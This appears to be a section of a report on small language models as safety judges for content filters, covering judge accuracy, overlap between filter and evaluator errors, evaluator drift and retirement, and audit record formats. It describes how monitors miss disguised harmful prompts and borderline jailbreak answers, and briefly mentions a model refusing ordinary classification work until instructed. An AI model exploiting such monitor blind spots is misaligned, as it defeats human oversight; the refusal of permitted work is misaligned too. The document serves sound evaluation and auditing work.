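The evaluators that need the least compute don't use a model. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested one that searches answers for set phrases. It labelled under 1% of the answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Small language models do far better, and in some tests they match large ones.

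In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers, the highest rate among four judges. The sample contained 100 answers that GPT-4o mini had flagged and 100 that it had passed, and two of the researchers labelled them without seeing any automated label. Most of GPT-4o mini's errors were harmful answers that it had passed, so the researchers conclude that their reported rates of harm are slightly too low.

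The underestimate may be more than mild. At 93% agreement, the judge made 14 errors in 200 answers, so if most were misses, at least eight of the 100 passed answers were harmful. Suppose there were eight misses and six false alarms. If the judge flags 10% of a chatbot's answers, the true share of harmful answers is 0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90 × 0.08, or about 17%. Passed answers usually far outnumber flagged ones, so even a modest miss rate among them can leave many harmful answers uncounted. The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to clean their training data, so a model trained on that data could learn to give the kinds of harmful answers the judge overlooks.

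*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two low-priced judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with three people on 80 answers. Severity ratings correlated at 0.82 between the judges and the people, and at 0.78 among the people. The judges and people agreed on whether an answer was unsafe with a kappa of 0.74. The correlation among the people is a useful baseline because it shows how well one more person would have done, but 80 answers are too few to reveal rare kinds of failure.

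Other comparisons favour larger judges. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to three kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o mini rated 100%, 100% and 98% of them harmless, and Sonnet 96%, 95% and 93%. The judges agreed on 92–95% of individual answers, but for two of the attacks Sonnet found harm in about one answer in 20 while GPT-4o mini found practically none. The researchers attribute the gap to borderline answers, such as refusals that still include some of the information. They did not use human labels to determine which judge was right.

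*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) does provide human labels. The paper used Jev as a safety judge during training and passed answers to GPT-4o mini when Jev's score fell in an uncertain band. On these uncertain cases, GPT-4o mini was clearly worse than the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 58.1% of the harmless answers, while GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8% of them and caught eight of the nine harmful ones.

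Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used a larger and a smaller judge from each of five model families, so their apology test is a good check on the effect of size. The table gives the absolute shift, in percentage points, that a superficial change caused in one chatbot's win rate over another.

| Larger and smaller judge | Added apology: larger | Added apology: smaller | Order of answers: larger | Order of answers: smaller |
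|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and 8B | 6 | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Command R Plus and Command R | 1 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Mistral Large and Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku | 4 | 10 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 13 | 12 | 15 | 23 |

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust. The columns on order support this, since the smaller judge was steadier in three of the five families. However, an evaluator that scores a filter usually reads one answer at a time, so the columns on apologies are more relevant, and the larger judge did better on those in four families.

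Combining several small judges doesn't remove the problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) took the majority vote of three judges with 4, 8 and 27 billion parameters on fifteen benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge as well as safety. All three agreed on about 22% of roughly 280,000 answers, while three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. Of the three pairs, the largest and smallest judges agreed least often. Coin tosses are too strict a comparison if some of the grading instructions allowed more than two labels, but a majority vote among judges that agree so little is still a weak basis for a safety score.

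### Specialist knowledge and indirect language

Small models store fewer facts, so a small evaluator may lack the knowledge to identify why an answer about drug doses or securities law is dangerous. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues that large models have the same problem in psychology. It reports that leading judges disagreed most on the measures most important for safety, and that one rated a response exemplary in a case where a person had the means of self-harm at hand. Its developers therefore trained a small local model on labels corrected by a psychologist, and claim that it grades more faithfully than any single leading model.

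That claim rests on one expert's corrections. Only the small judge was trained on that expert's standard, so it had an advantage over the large ones in any test against that standard. The result does suggest that training can supply the specialist knowledge for a narrow field, but it doesn't support using a small model there without that training.

Indirect language is difficult for both small and large models. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 54 outputs from three models, in scenarios where the meaning depended on implication or context. One of the three models was also the main judge, so it graded its own outputs. The main judge's risk labels matched the author's on 72.2% of the outputs, but giving every output the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The main judge did not reproduce the author's label for any of the 11 outputs the author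 marked as risky.

A larger, separate judge, Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, recognised six of the seven outputs that broke their instructions when the researcher told it the correct behaviour, but only three without that information. The self-grading judge also recognised three. Mistral Small matched none of the 11 risk labels in either case. The test is tiny, and the same person wrote the scenarios and the labels. Still, describing the expected behaviour in the judge's instructions made as much difference here as changing the judge, and it takes almost no effort.

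An evaluator's setup, rather than its model's size, may limit how well it handles long text. In the TikTok study, a first stage ran Llama 3.3 70B with room for only 512 tokens. That is enough for a comment, but a long chatbot answer would not fit, and an evaluator that read only the opening could miss harmful instructions later in the answer.

### Languages and unreadable verdicts

Judges often agree well with people in languages other than English. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports agreement on whether answers were safe, apparently measured as kappa, of 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, with 100 answers in each language. *Single Canonical Prompts* found a kappa of 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixed the two, and concludes that reliability did not degrade outside English. The last two estimates are about 0.1 lower than the one for English, but with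 only 55 to 75 answers in each group, the difference could be chance. Each study checked only one judge against people, so neither shows whether a smaller judge would do worse.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares two sizes of the same model on translated general-knowledge questions. At the highest reasoning setting, the 120-billion-parameter version scored 84.4% in French and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 80.7%. In Swahili they scored 72.7% and 63.5%, and in Yoruba 60.2% and 52.6%. The gap was about twice as large in the two African languages as in French. OpenAI cautions that this test measures chat ability, not classification under a policy. But a model that understands a language less well is likely to miss more harm in it, so these figures are a reason to test small evaluators in each language.

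Large models also return unreadable verdicts, so these failures are a poor argument against small models in particular. In *Adversarial Pragmatics*, every combination of judge and instructions gave correctly formatted labels for every output. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, GPT-4o mini returned a verdict on all 200 answers, while the far larger Claude Opus 5.5 returned none for eight of them. But some small judges do fail often, as did the guard models that answered prompts instead of classifying them. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, parsing failures left 245 of 300 items usable for Gemini 3 Flash.

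*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) instead counts a badly formatted verdict as an error, which at least keeps the item in the results. The remedy can also be simple. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, GPT-5 nano sometimes refused to classify large batches of text, so the researchers added an instruction to make it comply.

### When the filter and the evaluator miss the same prompts

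Suppose a sample of traffic contains 1,000 harmful prompts, a filter catches 800 of them, and the evaluator also recognises 800. The filter's true recall is 80%. The tester has no human labels, so the tester counts a prompt as harmful only if the evaluator recognises it.

| | Evaluator recognises | Evaluator misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter catches | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Filter misses | 40 | 160 | 200 |
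| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The reported recall is 760/800, or 95%. The calculation omits the 160 prompts that both models miss. If the two models' errors were independent, the evaluator would recognise 80% of both the caught prompts (640) and the missed ones (160). Reported recall would be 640/800, or 80%, which is the true recall.

With the same totals, the reported figure could range from 75%, if the evaluator recognised all 200 of the filter's misses, to 100%, if it recognised none. Knowing that an evaluator has 80% recall is therefore not enough to interpret its score for a filter.

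For this purpose, it matters more that the evaluator's errors are independent of the filter's than that they are few. If an evaluator recognised only 600 of the harmful prompts, but those 600 were a random sample, it would find that the filter caught about 480 and missed about 120, and would report a catch rate close to the true 80%. Real evaluators don't miss prompts at random, though. A weak one, like a weak filter, tends to recognise blunt requests and overlook disguised ones. If all 600 prompts it recognised were blunt ones that the filter had caught, it would report a catch rate of 100%.

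To correct the filter's measured recall, the tester needs the evaluator's recall on the prompts that the filter catches, which is 95%, and on those that it misses, which is 20%. Dividing 760 by 0.95 gives 800 caught prompts, and dividing 40 by 0.20 gives 200 missed prompts, so the corrected recall is 80%. Dividing both counts by the evaluator's overall recall of 0.80 gives 950 and 50, which leaves the filter's recall at 95%.

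The example also leaves out harmless prompts that the evaluator wrongly calls harmful. If the filter rightly passes most of them, they count as misses and lower the reported recall. The two kinds of error can cancel out, so a plausible score may conceal a large blind spot.

### How much judges' errors overlap

The usual measure of overlap between two judges' errors is the phi correlation, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges make exactly the same ones. In the example above it is 0.75. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average phi of 0.39 between pairs of judges on a language task unrelated to safety. If a filter and its evaluator each had 80% recall and their errors correlated at 0.39, the filter's reported recall would be about 88%.

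At that level of correlation, adding judges brings little new information. The number of independent judges that a panel of k is worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges and a φ of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* comes closest to testing the problem on safety labels. People found ten harmful answers among those that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten, Qwen3Guard labelled two unsafe, and gpt-oss caught one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the largest judges in the comparison, caught only that same one. If Jev had been the filter and GPT-4o mini the evaluator, the evaluation would have reported none of these ten misses, and a far more expensive evaluator would have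 reported only one.

Two people labelled the 200 answers and disagreed on 29, and the researchers used one designated person's label in those cases. If several of the ten answers were among those 29, the judges may have been applying a more lenient but defensible standard. The result is a warning that judges can miss such answers, but ten answers are too few to estimate how often they do. A judge that catches none of ten could still catch up to a quarter of similar ones.

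Rao and Callison-Burch have much more data, though mostly on quality ratings. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the error, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing uncertain cases from a decision model to one of the low-priced LLM judges therefore gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, and using the vendors' more expensive models gained even less. Some of these errors may not be real, because the human raters worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while all the judges read the researchers' version. The judges could have agreed with one another because they had the same task.

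Taking the evaluator from a different company than the filter is an easy precaution that may reduce the overlap in their errors, but the tester still has to measure that overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first studied multiple-choice questions and the second human preferences, which may explain the difference, and neither used safety labels.

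*Correlated Errors* also found that the most accurate models had the most similar errors. A larger evaluator would make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes might be more likely to match those of a good filter.

### The evidence that size predicts little

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are the clearest example of a small model performing about as well as a large one. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted its labels for a text as correct only if they matched the reference labels for every policy. It also reported F1 scores on two public test sets.

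| Model | Accuracy on several policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |

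The 20-billion-parameter model slightly outscored gpt-5-thinking, a general model that OpenAI describes as much larger. On this task, training to apply policies raised scores much more than a sixfold increase in size did. The training added 11.5 points to the smaller gpt-oss model and 13.8 to the larger, while going from 20 to 120 billion parameters added only 2.7.

The scores look low because the scoring is strict. If there were five policies and a model's errors on them were independent, 43.6% would correspond to about 85% accuracy on each policy, and 46.3% to about 86%. OpenAI gives neither the number of policies nor the number of texts. If there were 1,000 texts, a 2.7-point gap could be due to chance, and the 0.4-point gap between the 20B model and gpt-5-thinking certainly could. The 20B model still made at least one mistake on more than half the texts, so its labels would be unreliable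 as a reference for several policies at once.

Vendors make similar claims. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026), who co-founded the company that uses CoPE in its product, writes that this 9-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4o at labelling content under any given policy. He also reports a related test of a filter that his company built in about an hour to detect requests to undress real people. He acknowledges that he had not tried the filter on a second dataset and expected it to be somewhat less accurate there.

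The weak correlation between size and recall on the 14-model benchmark (r = 0.21) may not support the same conclusion, because a classifier, Perspective, made most of the benchmark's labels. A classifier's labels can hide the advantage of larger models or even make them look worse. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 texts and gets 850 right. A large model is right on 95% of the texts, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. It will match the labels on 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 82%. A small model is right on only 87%, but it repeats 100 of the classifier's 150 mistakes. It is then right on the other 50 and on 820 of the correctly labelled texts, so it matches 820 + 100 labels, or 92%, and appears ten points better than the large model.

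Even if the small model's errors were independent too, the labels would shrink the measured gap between the models. A difference of eight points in true accuracy would appear as 8 × (2 × 0.85 − 1), or 5.6 points. If a study with classifier-made labels finds no effect of size, there may therefore be no effect, or the labels may have hidden it. OpenAI's result could have the same weakness, since OpenAI doesn't explain who or what produced the labels it calls a "golden set".

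A small model trained to apply written policies can probably match a much larger general-purpose model on clear cases. The evidence for small models is weaker on borderline answers and in languages with little training data. None of these results shows whether a small model's errors overlap with a particular filter's, which the tester needs to know before using the model to evaluate that filter.

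### Tests for a small evaluator

A tester can easily measure that overlap by running the filter and the evaluator on the same known harmful prompts and counting those that both miss. If each misses 200 of 1,000 prompts and their errors are independent, both will miss about 40. A somewhat higher count is normal because some prompts are difficult for every model, but 160 would mean that the evaluator cannot score this filter without a correction. Public collections contain only harms that somebody has already thought of, so people also need to read a random sample of live text that both models passed.

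Like any other judge, the evaluator has to agree with the majority of a human panel on the human-labelled sample about as often as one more person would. Its recall on the harmful items has to be reported separately. Both results have to hold in each language and specialist field in which the tester will use the scores. If an evaluator recognised 24 of 30 harmful answers in one language, its true recall in that language could be anywhere from 61% to 92%. With a sample of that size, a tester could detect a fall in recall to 20%, but could not show that the evaluator works equally well in two languages.

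The evaluator's instructions also need testing. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), researchers gave a Claude Sonnet judge 12 versions of its instructions, and the measured share of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models they tested, rewording alone moved the rate by an average of 10.8 points. Sonnet is not a small model, so a small evaluator needs at least as much testing. If rewording its instructions changes the result by more than the difference between two filters, its scores cannot be used to rank them.

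The tester also has to decide in advance how to treat unreadable verdicts, and report how many there were. A pass applies only to one version of the evaluator, with one set of instructions, scoring one filter. If the developer later retrains the filter on labels from that evaluator, the two models' errors will probably overlap more, and the tester will have to recount the cases that both miss.

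## What the evaluation date and the named evaluator let an auditor check

An auditor often reads an evaluation months after the test, and the filter, the evaluator model or the safety policy may have changed since then. The test date and the evaluator's name help the auditor decide whether the result still applies. But an evaluation involves several dates, and "evaluator" can mean the organisation that ran the test or the model that scored it.

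### Five dates and two evaluators

Here is an invented record for version 2 of a filter:

| Event | Date | What the date helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the test set | March 2025 | Whether the filter's developer could have trained on it |
| Release of the filter | January 2026 | Whether the operator could be using the tested version |
| Test run | February 2026 | Which versions of the filter and evaluator model existed then |
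| Last change of policy | June 2026 | Whether the labels follow the current rules |
| Publication of the record | August 2026 | When others could first read the result |

If the operator switched to version 2.1 in July, an auditor who knew only the publication date might assume that the test covered version 2.1 and the June policy. The date of the test run makes it very unlikely that the test covered either.

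The evaluating organisation and the evaluator model need separate entries. An entry that reads only "evaluator: OpenAI" could mean that OpenAI ran the evaluation or that an OpenAI model supplied the labels. The organisation chooses the test set, the threshold and the results to publish, so an auditor checks whether it gains from a good score. The model supplies the labels, so the auditor checks how often it is wrong and whether it misses the same prompts as the filter. An independent laboratory can score a filter with a judge made by the filter's developer, and a developer can score its own filter with a competitor's judge.

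### Whether the tested filter is the one in use

An auditor can use dates to rule out a match between the tested filter and the deployed one, but not to confirm it. If the deployed version came out after the test, the test did not cover it, unless the developer supplied an early copy. If the deployed version came out before the test, the tester may still have used an older one. The auditor therefore needs to know the exact version tested, which published results don't always identify clearly. The 14-model benchmark, for example, gives two different sizes for DynaGuard.

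The threshold has to match too. If the filter takes its policy as input, the auditor also needs the policy text the tester supplied.

### Whether the result is out of date

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines an audit result's "temporal validity" as the period during which it accurately describes what the audited model name returns. The result itself doesn't show when that period has ended, so the auditor has to look for changes made since the test.

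In the invented record, the policy changed four months after the test, so the labels follow the old rules. If the tester kept the prompts and the filter's verdicts, people can relabel the prompts under the new policy and recalculate recall without running the filter again. A filter like gpt-oss-safeguard would need to be rerun, because it takes the policy as input and might give different verdicts under the new one.

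A result can also go out of date even if nobody changes a model. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge comes to agree less with people as users' behaviour, the policy or the mix of cases changes. For example, a judge that agreed with people in February might do worse by October if users had started to disguise their requests in a new way. The auditor would need a recent human-labelled sample to detect this.

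### Whether the filter could have trained on the test set

The invented test set came out ten months before the filter, so the developer could have trained on it, though the dates don't show that this happened. If the test set had come out after the filter, the developer could not have used the published version, but new test sets sometimes reuse older public prompts.

The release date is also only a proxy for the date training ended. If a company keeps retraining a hosted filter, its training data may include a test set published long after the filter was first released.

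The same check applies to the evaluator model, because contamination can also inflate a judge's measured accuracy.

### Whether the filter and the evaluator are related

An auditor who knows the names of the filter and the evaluator model can look up who made each one and which base model its developer started from. Company names alone are not enough to rule out a shared base model. Meta built Llama Guard from Llama 2, and another company could fine-tune Llama 2 and sell the result under its own name.

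Two models can also be related through their training labels. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the toxicity classifier Perspective, and found that researchers had used it to label data, to remove toxic text from training data and to grade the resulting models. If Perspective graded a filter that had learned from its labels, an auditor could not tell from the filter's name and base model that the two were related.

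A family connection between the two models is a reason to measure how much their errors overlap, but it doesn't show that the errors overlap. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeArena* that a judge's preference for its own answers is hard to audit when the judge's weights are closed.

### Which error rates apply to the judge

An auditor who knows the judge's exact version can look for studies that compared its verdicts with human labels. The model family's name is not specific enough for this, because different generations of Llama Guard flagged very different shares of the same requests.

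The auditor also cannot assume that a newer version is at least as accurate as the one it replaces. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, none of nine comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax, a hosted model, showed a reliable difference in accuracy. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query, new versions misjudged some items that their predecessors had judged correctly.

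Published error rates also have to come from material similar to what the auditor is checking. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate is much higher on stories, for example, so an auditor of a storytelling chatbot would need that rate.

An auditor who knows which evaluator was used can sometimes find a fault that no error rate would suggest. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If a tester used it on long chatbot answers, it could not have detected anything harmful beyond that limit.

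### Hosted evaluators that change or disappear

All these checks depend on the evaluator's name still referring to the same model. The best-documented exception is Perspective. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts that Perspective scored as toxic had fallen to 11,676, from 21,744 in the dataset's published scores, which dated from before September 2020. The paper reports a 49% reduction, but its counts give 46%.

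They also rescored stored answers from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then only about six months old. The share of answers scored as toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. At least 11 of the models that changed places did so only because other models' scores had changed. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. The models had not become safer, because the answers were the same as before.

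Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, is closing it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat an old Perspective evaluation. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so an auditor will be able to look up the scores for those texts but not score new ones.

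In September 2025, Facchini asked four large language models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in name and university. A year later, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the host of a DeepSeek model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

Facchini sent GPT-4.1 identical prompts in both years, using a model name that included the release date. In the later year, the extra investment that GPT-4.1 gave to founders from elite universities was about four-fifths as large as before. This is worrying because users rely on a dated name to identify a fixed version. The evidence is not quite complete, since Facchini's software did not save the model name that OpenAI returned in 2025.

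In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two evaluations that name Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge could therefore have used different models, and an auditor would need the dates of the test runs to work out which model each one used. Facchini found that providers' notice of such changes ranged from none to six months.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examined 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months. The retirement date could also depend on the host. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services in February 2026, but Google Cloud kept it longer.

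A provider's recommended replacement may give different verdicts from the model it replaces. Groq, a company that hosts models, recommended gpt-oss 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models on 50 cases that required a decision to approve or decline, and the models disagreed on 19. Llama approved 23 cases, and gpt-oss approved six. The models ran with different settings for length and reasoning, which may explain part of the gap.

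Other evaluators have stayed the same. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports consistent results from commercial moderation services tested in spring 2024 and again that summer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used an older OpenAI moderation model whose name ended in "latest" and gave no date. The paper dated the version to July 2024 by sending the model inputs from an earlier study and getting matching outputs. An auditor with stored outputs can use the same method to check whether an evaluator has changed.

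### Rescoring an earlier audit

Stored outputs also help when two audits use different judges. Suppose a company has its input filter audited in 2025 and 2026, on a new sample of user prompts each time. In 2025, judge A labels 1,000 prompts harmful. The filter blocked 880 of them, so its measured recall is 88%. In 2026, judge B labels 1,000 prompts harmful, and an updated filter blocked 930 of them, or 93%. The company announces a five-percentage-point improvement.

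To check this claim, an auditor has judge B label all the stored prompts from 2025 and leaves the filter's 2025 verdicts unchanged. Judge B labels 900 of the 1,000 prompts harmful, and no others.

| Prompts from the 2025 audit | Blocked | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful according to judge A | 880 | 120 | 88% |
| Harmful according to judge B | 819 | 81 | 91% |
| Harmful according to judge A only | 61 | 39 | 61% |

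On the 2025 prompts, switching to Judge B raises recall by three points even though the filter's verdicts are identical, because Judge B leaves out 100 prompts on which the filter did badly.

The other two points could come from the updated filter or from easier prompts in 2026. Running the updated filter on the 2025 prompts would distinguish between these explanations. The two points could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for a difference between samples of this size runs from slightly below zero to about 4.5 points.

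If the provider hasn't retired judge A, the auditor can also reverse the test by having judge A label the 2026 prompts. Suppose this gives a recall of 92%. The change of judge then accounts for one percentage point on the 2026 prompts, compared with three on the 2025 prompts. The two results differ because the judges disagree more about some prompts than others, so the auditor should report both.

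People would have to read the 100 disputed prompts to find out which judge is right, because rescoring doesn't show that. If they found all 100 harmful and agreed with the judges about the rest, the original 88% would be correct for 2025, and judge B's 91% would be too high.

An organisation can make later comparisons easier by keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring them regularly. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of public benchmarks do this whenever they add a model, and that researchers publish the date of scoring. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds human labels to the fixed set. Because the texts and labels never change, a lasting change in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge, not the product. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

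Li also tested a common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test each time a new result arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition added another chance of error.

The fixed set can be small if the change is large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied five judge version changes using student essays. All five altered how severely the judges graded, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

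What to do next depends on how the judge has changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, recommend adjusting the scale if the new judge is stricter or more lenient but still ranks items in the same order. If the order has changed, no adjustment can recover it, so the tester has to rescore the old items. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the tester shouldn't use it.

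Zhang and Yang found this last problem when they tested judges on research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments differed between proposals. Its average score was higher than its predecessor's, so a tester who checked only the average would have concluded that it was just more lenient.

Li, Sunkavalli, and Zhang and Yang all studied judgements of quality. Their methods should work for safety labels too, but a safety judge may need a larger fixed set, especially if harmful texts are rare in it.

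### JudgeArena's run record

Rescoring requires a detailed record of the original run. JudgeArena, open-source software by Lushtaku and colleagues, produces one automatically. It uses LLM judges to compare the general quality of chatbots' answers, but an auditor of a safety filter could use most of the fields in its records.

| Information recorded | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Start time, end time and duration | When the judge scored the answers |
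| Exact command and all settings, including defaults | Which judge the tester named and how it ran |
| Software versions and code commit | Which code produced the result |
| Hashes of the judge's instructions | Whether two runs used the same instructions |
| Hash of the prompts' index numbers | Whether two runs selected the same prompts |
| Counts of wins, losses, ties and missing results | How the software calculated the score |
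| Names and sizes of the output files | Whether any files are missing |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. Two organisations can therefore compare hashes to confirm that they gave a judge the same instructions. If the hashes differ, the auditor needs the instructions themselves to find out what changed.

Lushtaku and colleagues include a sample record of a run on 27 February 2026, from 12:51:24 to 12:56:50 UTC. One chatbot had 3 wins, 23 losses and 2 ties against another, with 2 results missing and a win rate of 0.143. Counting each tie as half a win gives 4 out of 28, or 0.143, so the software must have left out the missing results. Counting them as losses would have given 0.133. In a safety test, the same arithmetic would show how the tester had treated unreadable verdicts.

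Some edits would not show up in the record. The hash of the index numbers would stay the same if somebody edited a prompt without moving it, as would a file's size if somebody changed a 3 to a 7. Hashing the prompts and output files themselves would expose both changes.

The most important gap is that the record includes the judge's name but no hash of its weights. Lushtaku and colleagues write that the recorded information is enough to reconstruct any evaluation, but they acknowledge that hosted models can change and that some GPU calculations don't repeat exactly. Their claim is therefore too strong for a hosted judge. If the judge's weights are downloadable, a tester can record the exact revision, as Zhang and Yang did.

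A tester using this format for a safety filter would need to add the filter's version and threshold, the safety policy, the test set's release date and the evaluating organisation's name.

### What a complete record leaves out

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show whether the labels were right. An auditor could confirm the version of JailJudge, the date of the run and the hash of every file, and still not discover that the test set labels the cinnamon cure for diabetes as safe.

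The record of one run also doesn't show how many other runs the organisation left unpublished. Suppose a filter's true recall is 88%, and its developer tests it on five separate samples of 200 harmful prompts. The best of the five results will be about 91% on average. If the developer publishes only that one, every field in the record can be accurate while the score is about three points too high. An auditor could guard against this by asking the developer to register each test before running it.

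To check the labels, people have to read a random sample of the stored texts, including those that both the filter and the judge passed. An organisation that keeps only the flagged texts, perhaps to save storage or protect users' privacy, makes this check impossible.

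## How reporting formats and audit rules record this information

JudgeArena writes its record automatically, but auditors usually work from papers, leaderboards and logs from other software, which all use different formats. Researchers have proposed common formats, and governments have begun to advise testers on what to publish. Most of this work covers AI models in general, so a record often has no obvious place for facts that matter for a safety filter, such as its threshold.

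### The Every Eval Ever format

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard format for evaluation results and a public collection that uses it. In May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Some records came from converters, which are programs that translate the logs of common testing software into the format. Contributors copied other records from papers and leaderboards.

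Each record describes one run of one model. These are the entries that matter most to an auditor:

| Information | Required? |
|---|---|
| Time of the test run | No |
| Time when somebody created the record | Yes |
| Organisation that supplied the result | Yes |
| Relationship between the evaluator and the model's developer | Yes |
| Name of the tested model | Yes |
| Hosting service or local software that ran the model | No |
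| Testing software and its version | Yes, but "unknown" is a valid entry |
| Judge model and its instructions | No |
| Individual prompts, answers and scores | No |

Batzner and colleagues kept the list of required entries short because a stricter format would have excluded many existing results. That is sensible for a collection, but a valid record may lack the date an auditor needs. If a contributor copied a February result into the collection in October, the format would require only the October date. Without the February date, an auditor could not tell whether the test came before or after a policy change in June.

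The time a test was run is often missing. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, which collects comments on the format from the coalition of researchers behind it, one participant writes that the run time often isn't available for results copied from elsewhere. A completed entry may also be wrong. The converter for HELM, a widely used testing program, takes the run time from the earliest request in the log, but enters the retrieval time if the log has no request times. An auditor who finds the same time entered for the run and the retrieval should suspect that nobody recorded when the test took place.

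The organisation named in the record may not have run the test either. The collection lists alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, as the source of 71% of its runs, presumably because contributors took the results from papers available there. An auditor would have to check the paper to learn who ran one of those tests.

The relationship entry is more helpful because it separates a developer's tests of its own model from an outsider's. But in July 2026 EvalEval still listed an open request for a clearer definition of this entry. One reviewer asked why it covered the evaluator's relationship to the model but not to the dataset's makers. This gap matters for filters because if an independent laboratory tested WildGuard on WildGuardTest, the laboratory would correctly be recorded as "third party", even though the Allen Institute for AI made both the filter and the test. Another reviewer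 suggested naming the evaluator, the dataset's creator, the model's creator and the contributor separately. An auditor could then work out all the relationships instead of relying on a single label.

### Judges and individual items

The format has optional entries for the judge's name, its instructions, and the rule for combining several judges' votes. The converter for Inspect AI, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, fills in the name and instructions when the log contains them. An empty entry could mean that the tester used no judge or that nobody recorded the judge's details. The format has no dedicated entry for the judge's recall or false positive rate, so an auditor would have to look those up elsewhere.

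A test record may omit a model that produced the reference labels before the test. Perspective supplied 85% of the labels in the 14-model benchmark, but the testers compared the guard models' verdicts with the stored labels and used no judge to score them. A record of that test could correctly leave the judge entry empty, and the reader would learn about Perspective only from a description of the dataset.

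The optional file of individual items can supply much of the information missing from the main record. It can include a hash of each prompt together with its reference answer, and the main record can include a checksum (a hash of the whole file), but JudgeArena's record has neither.

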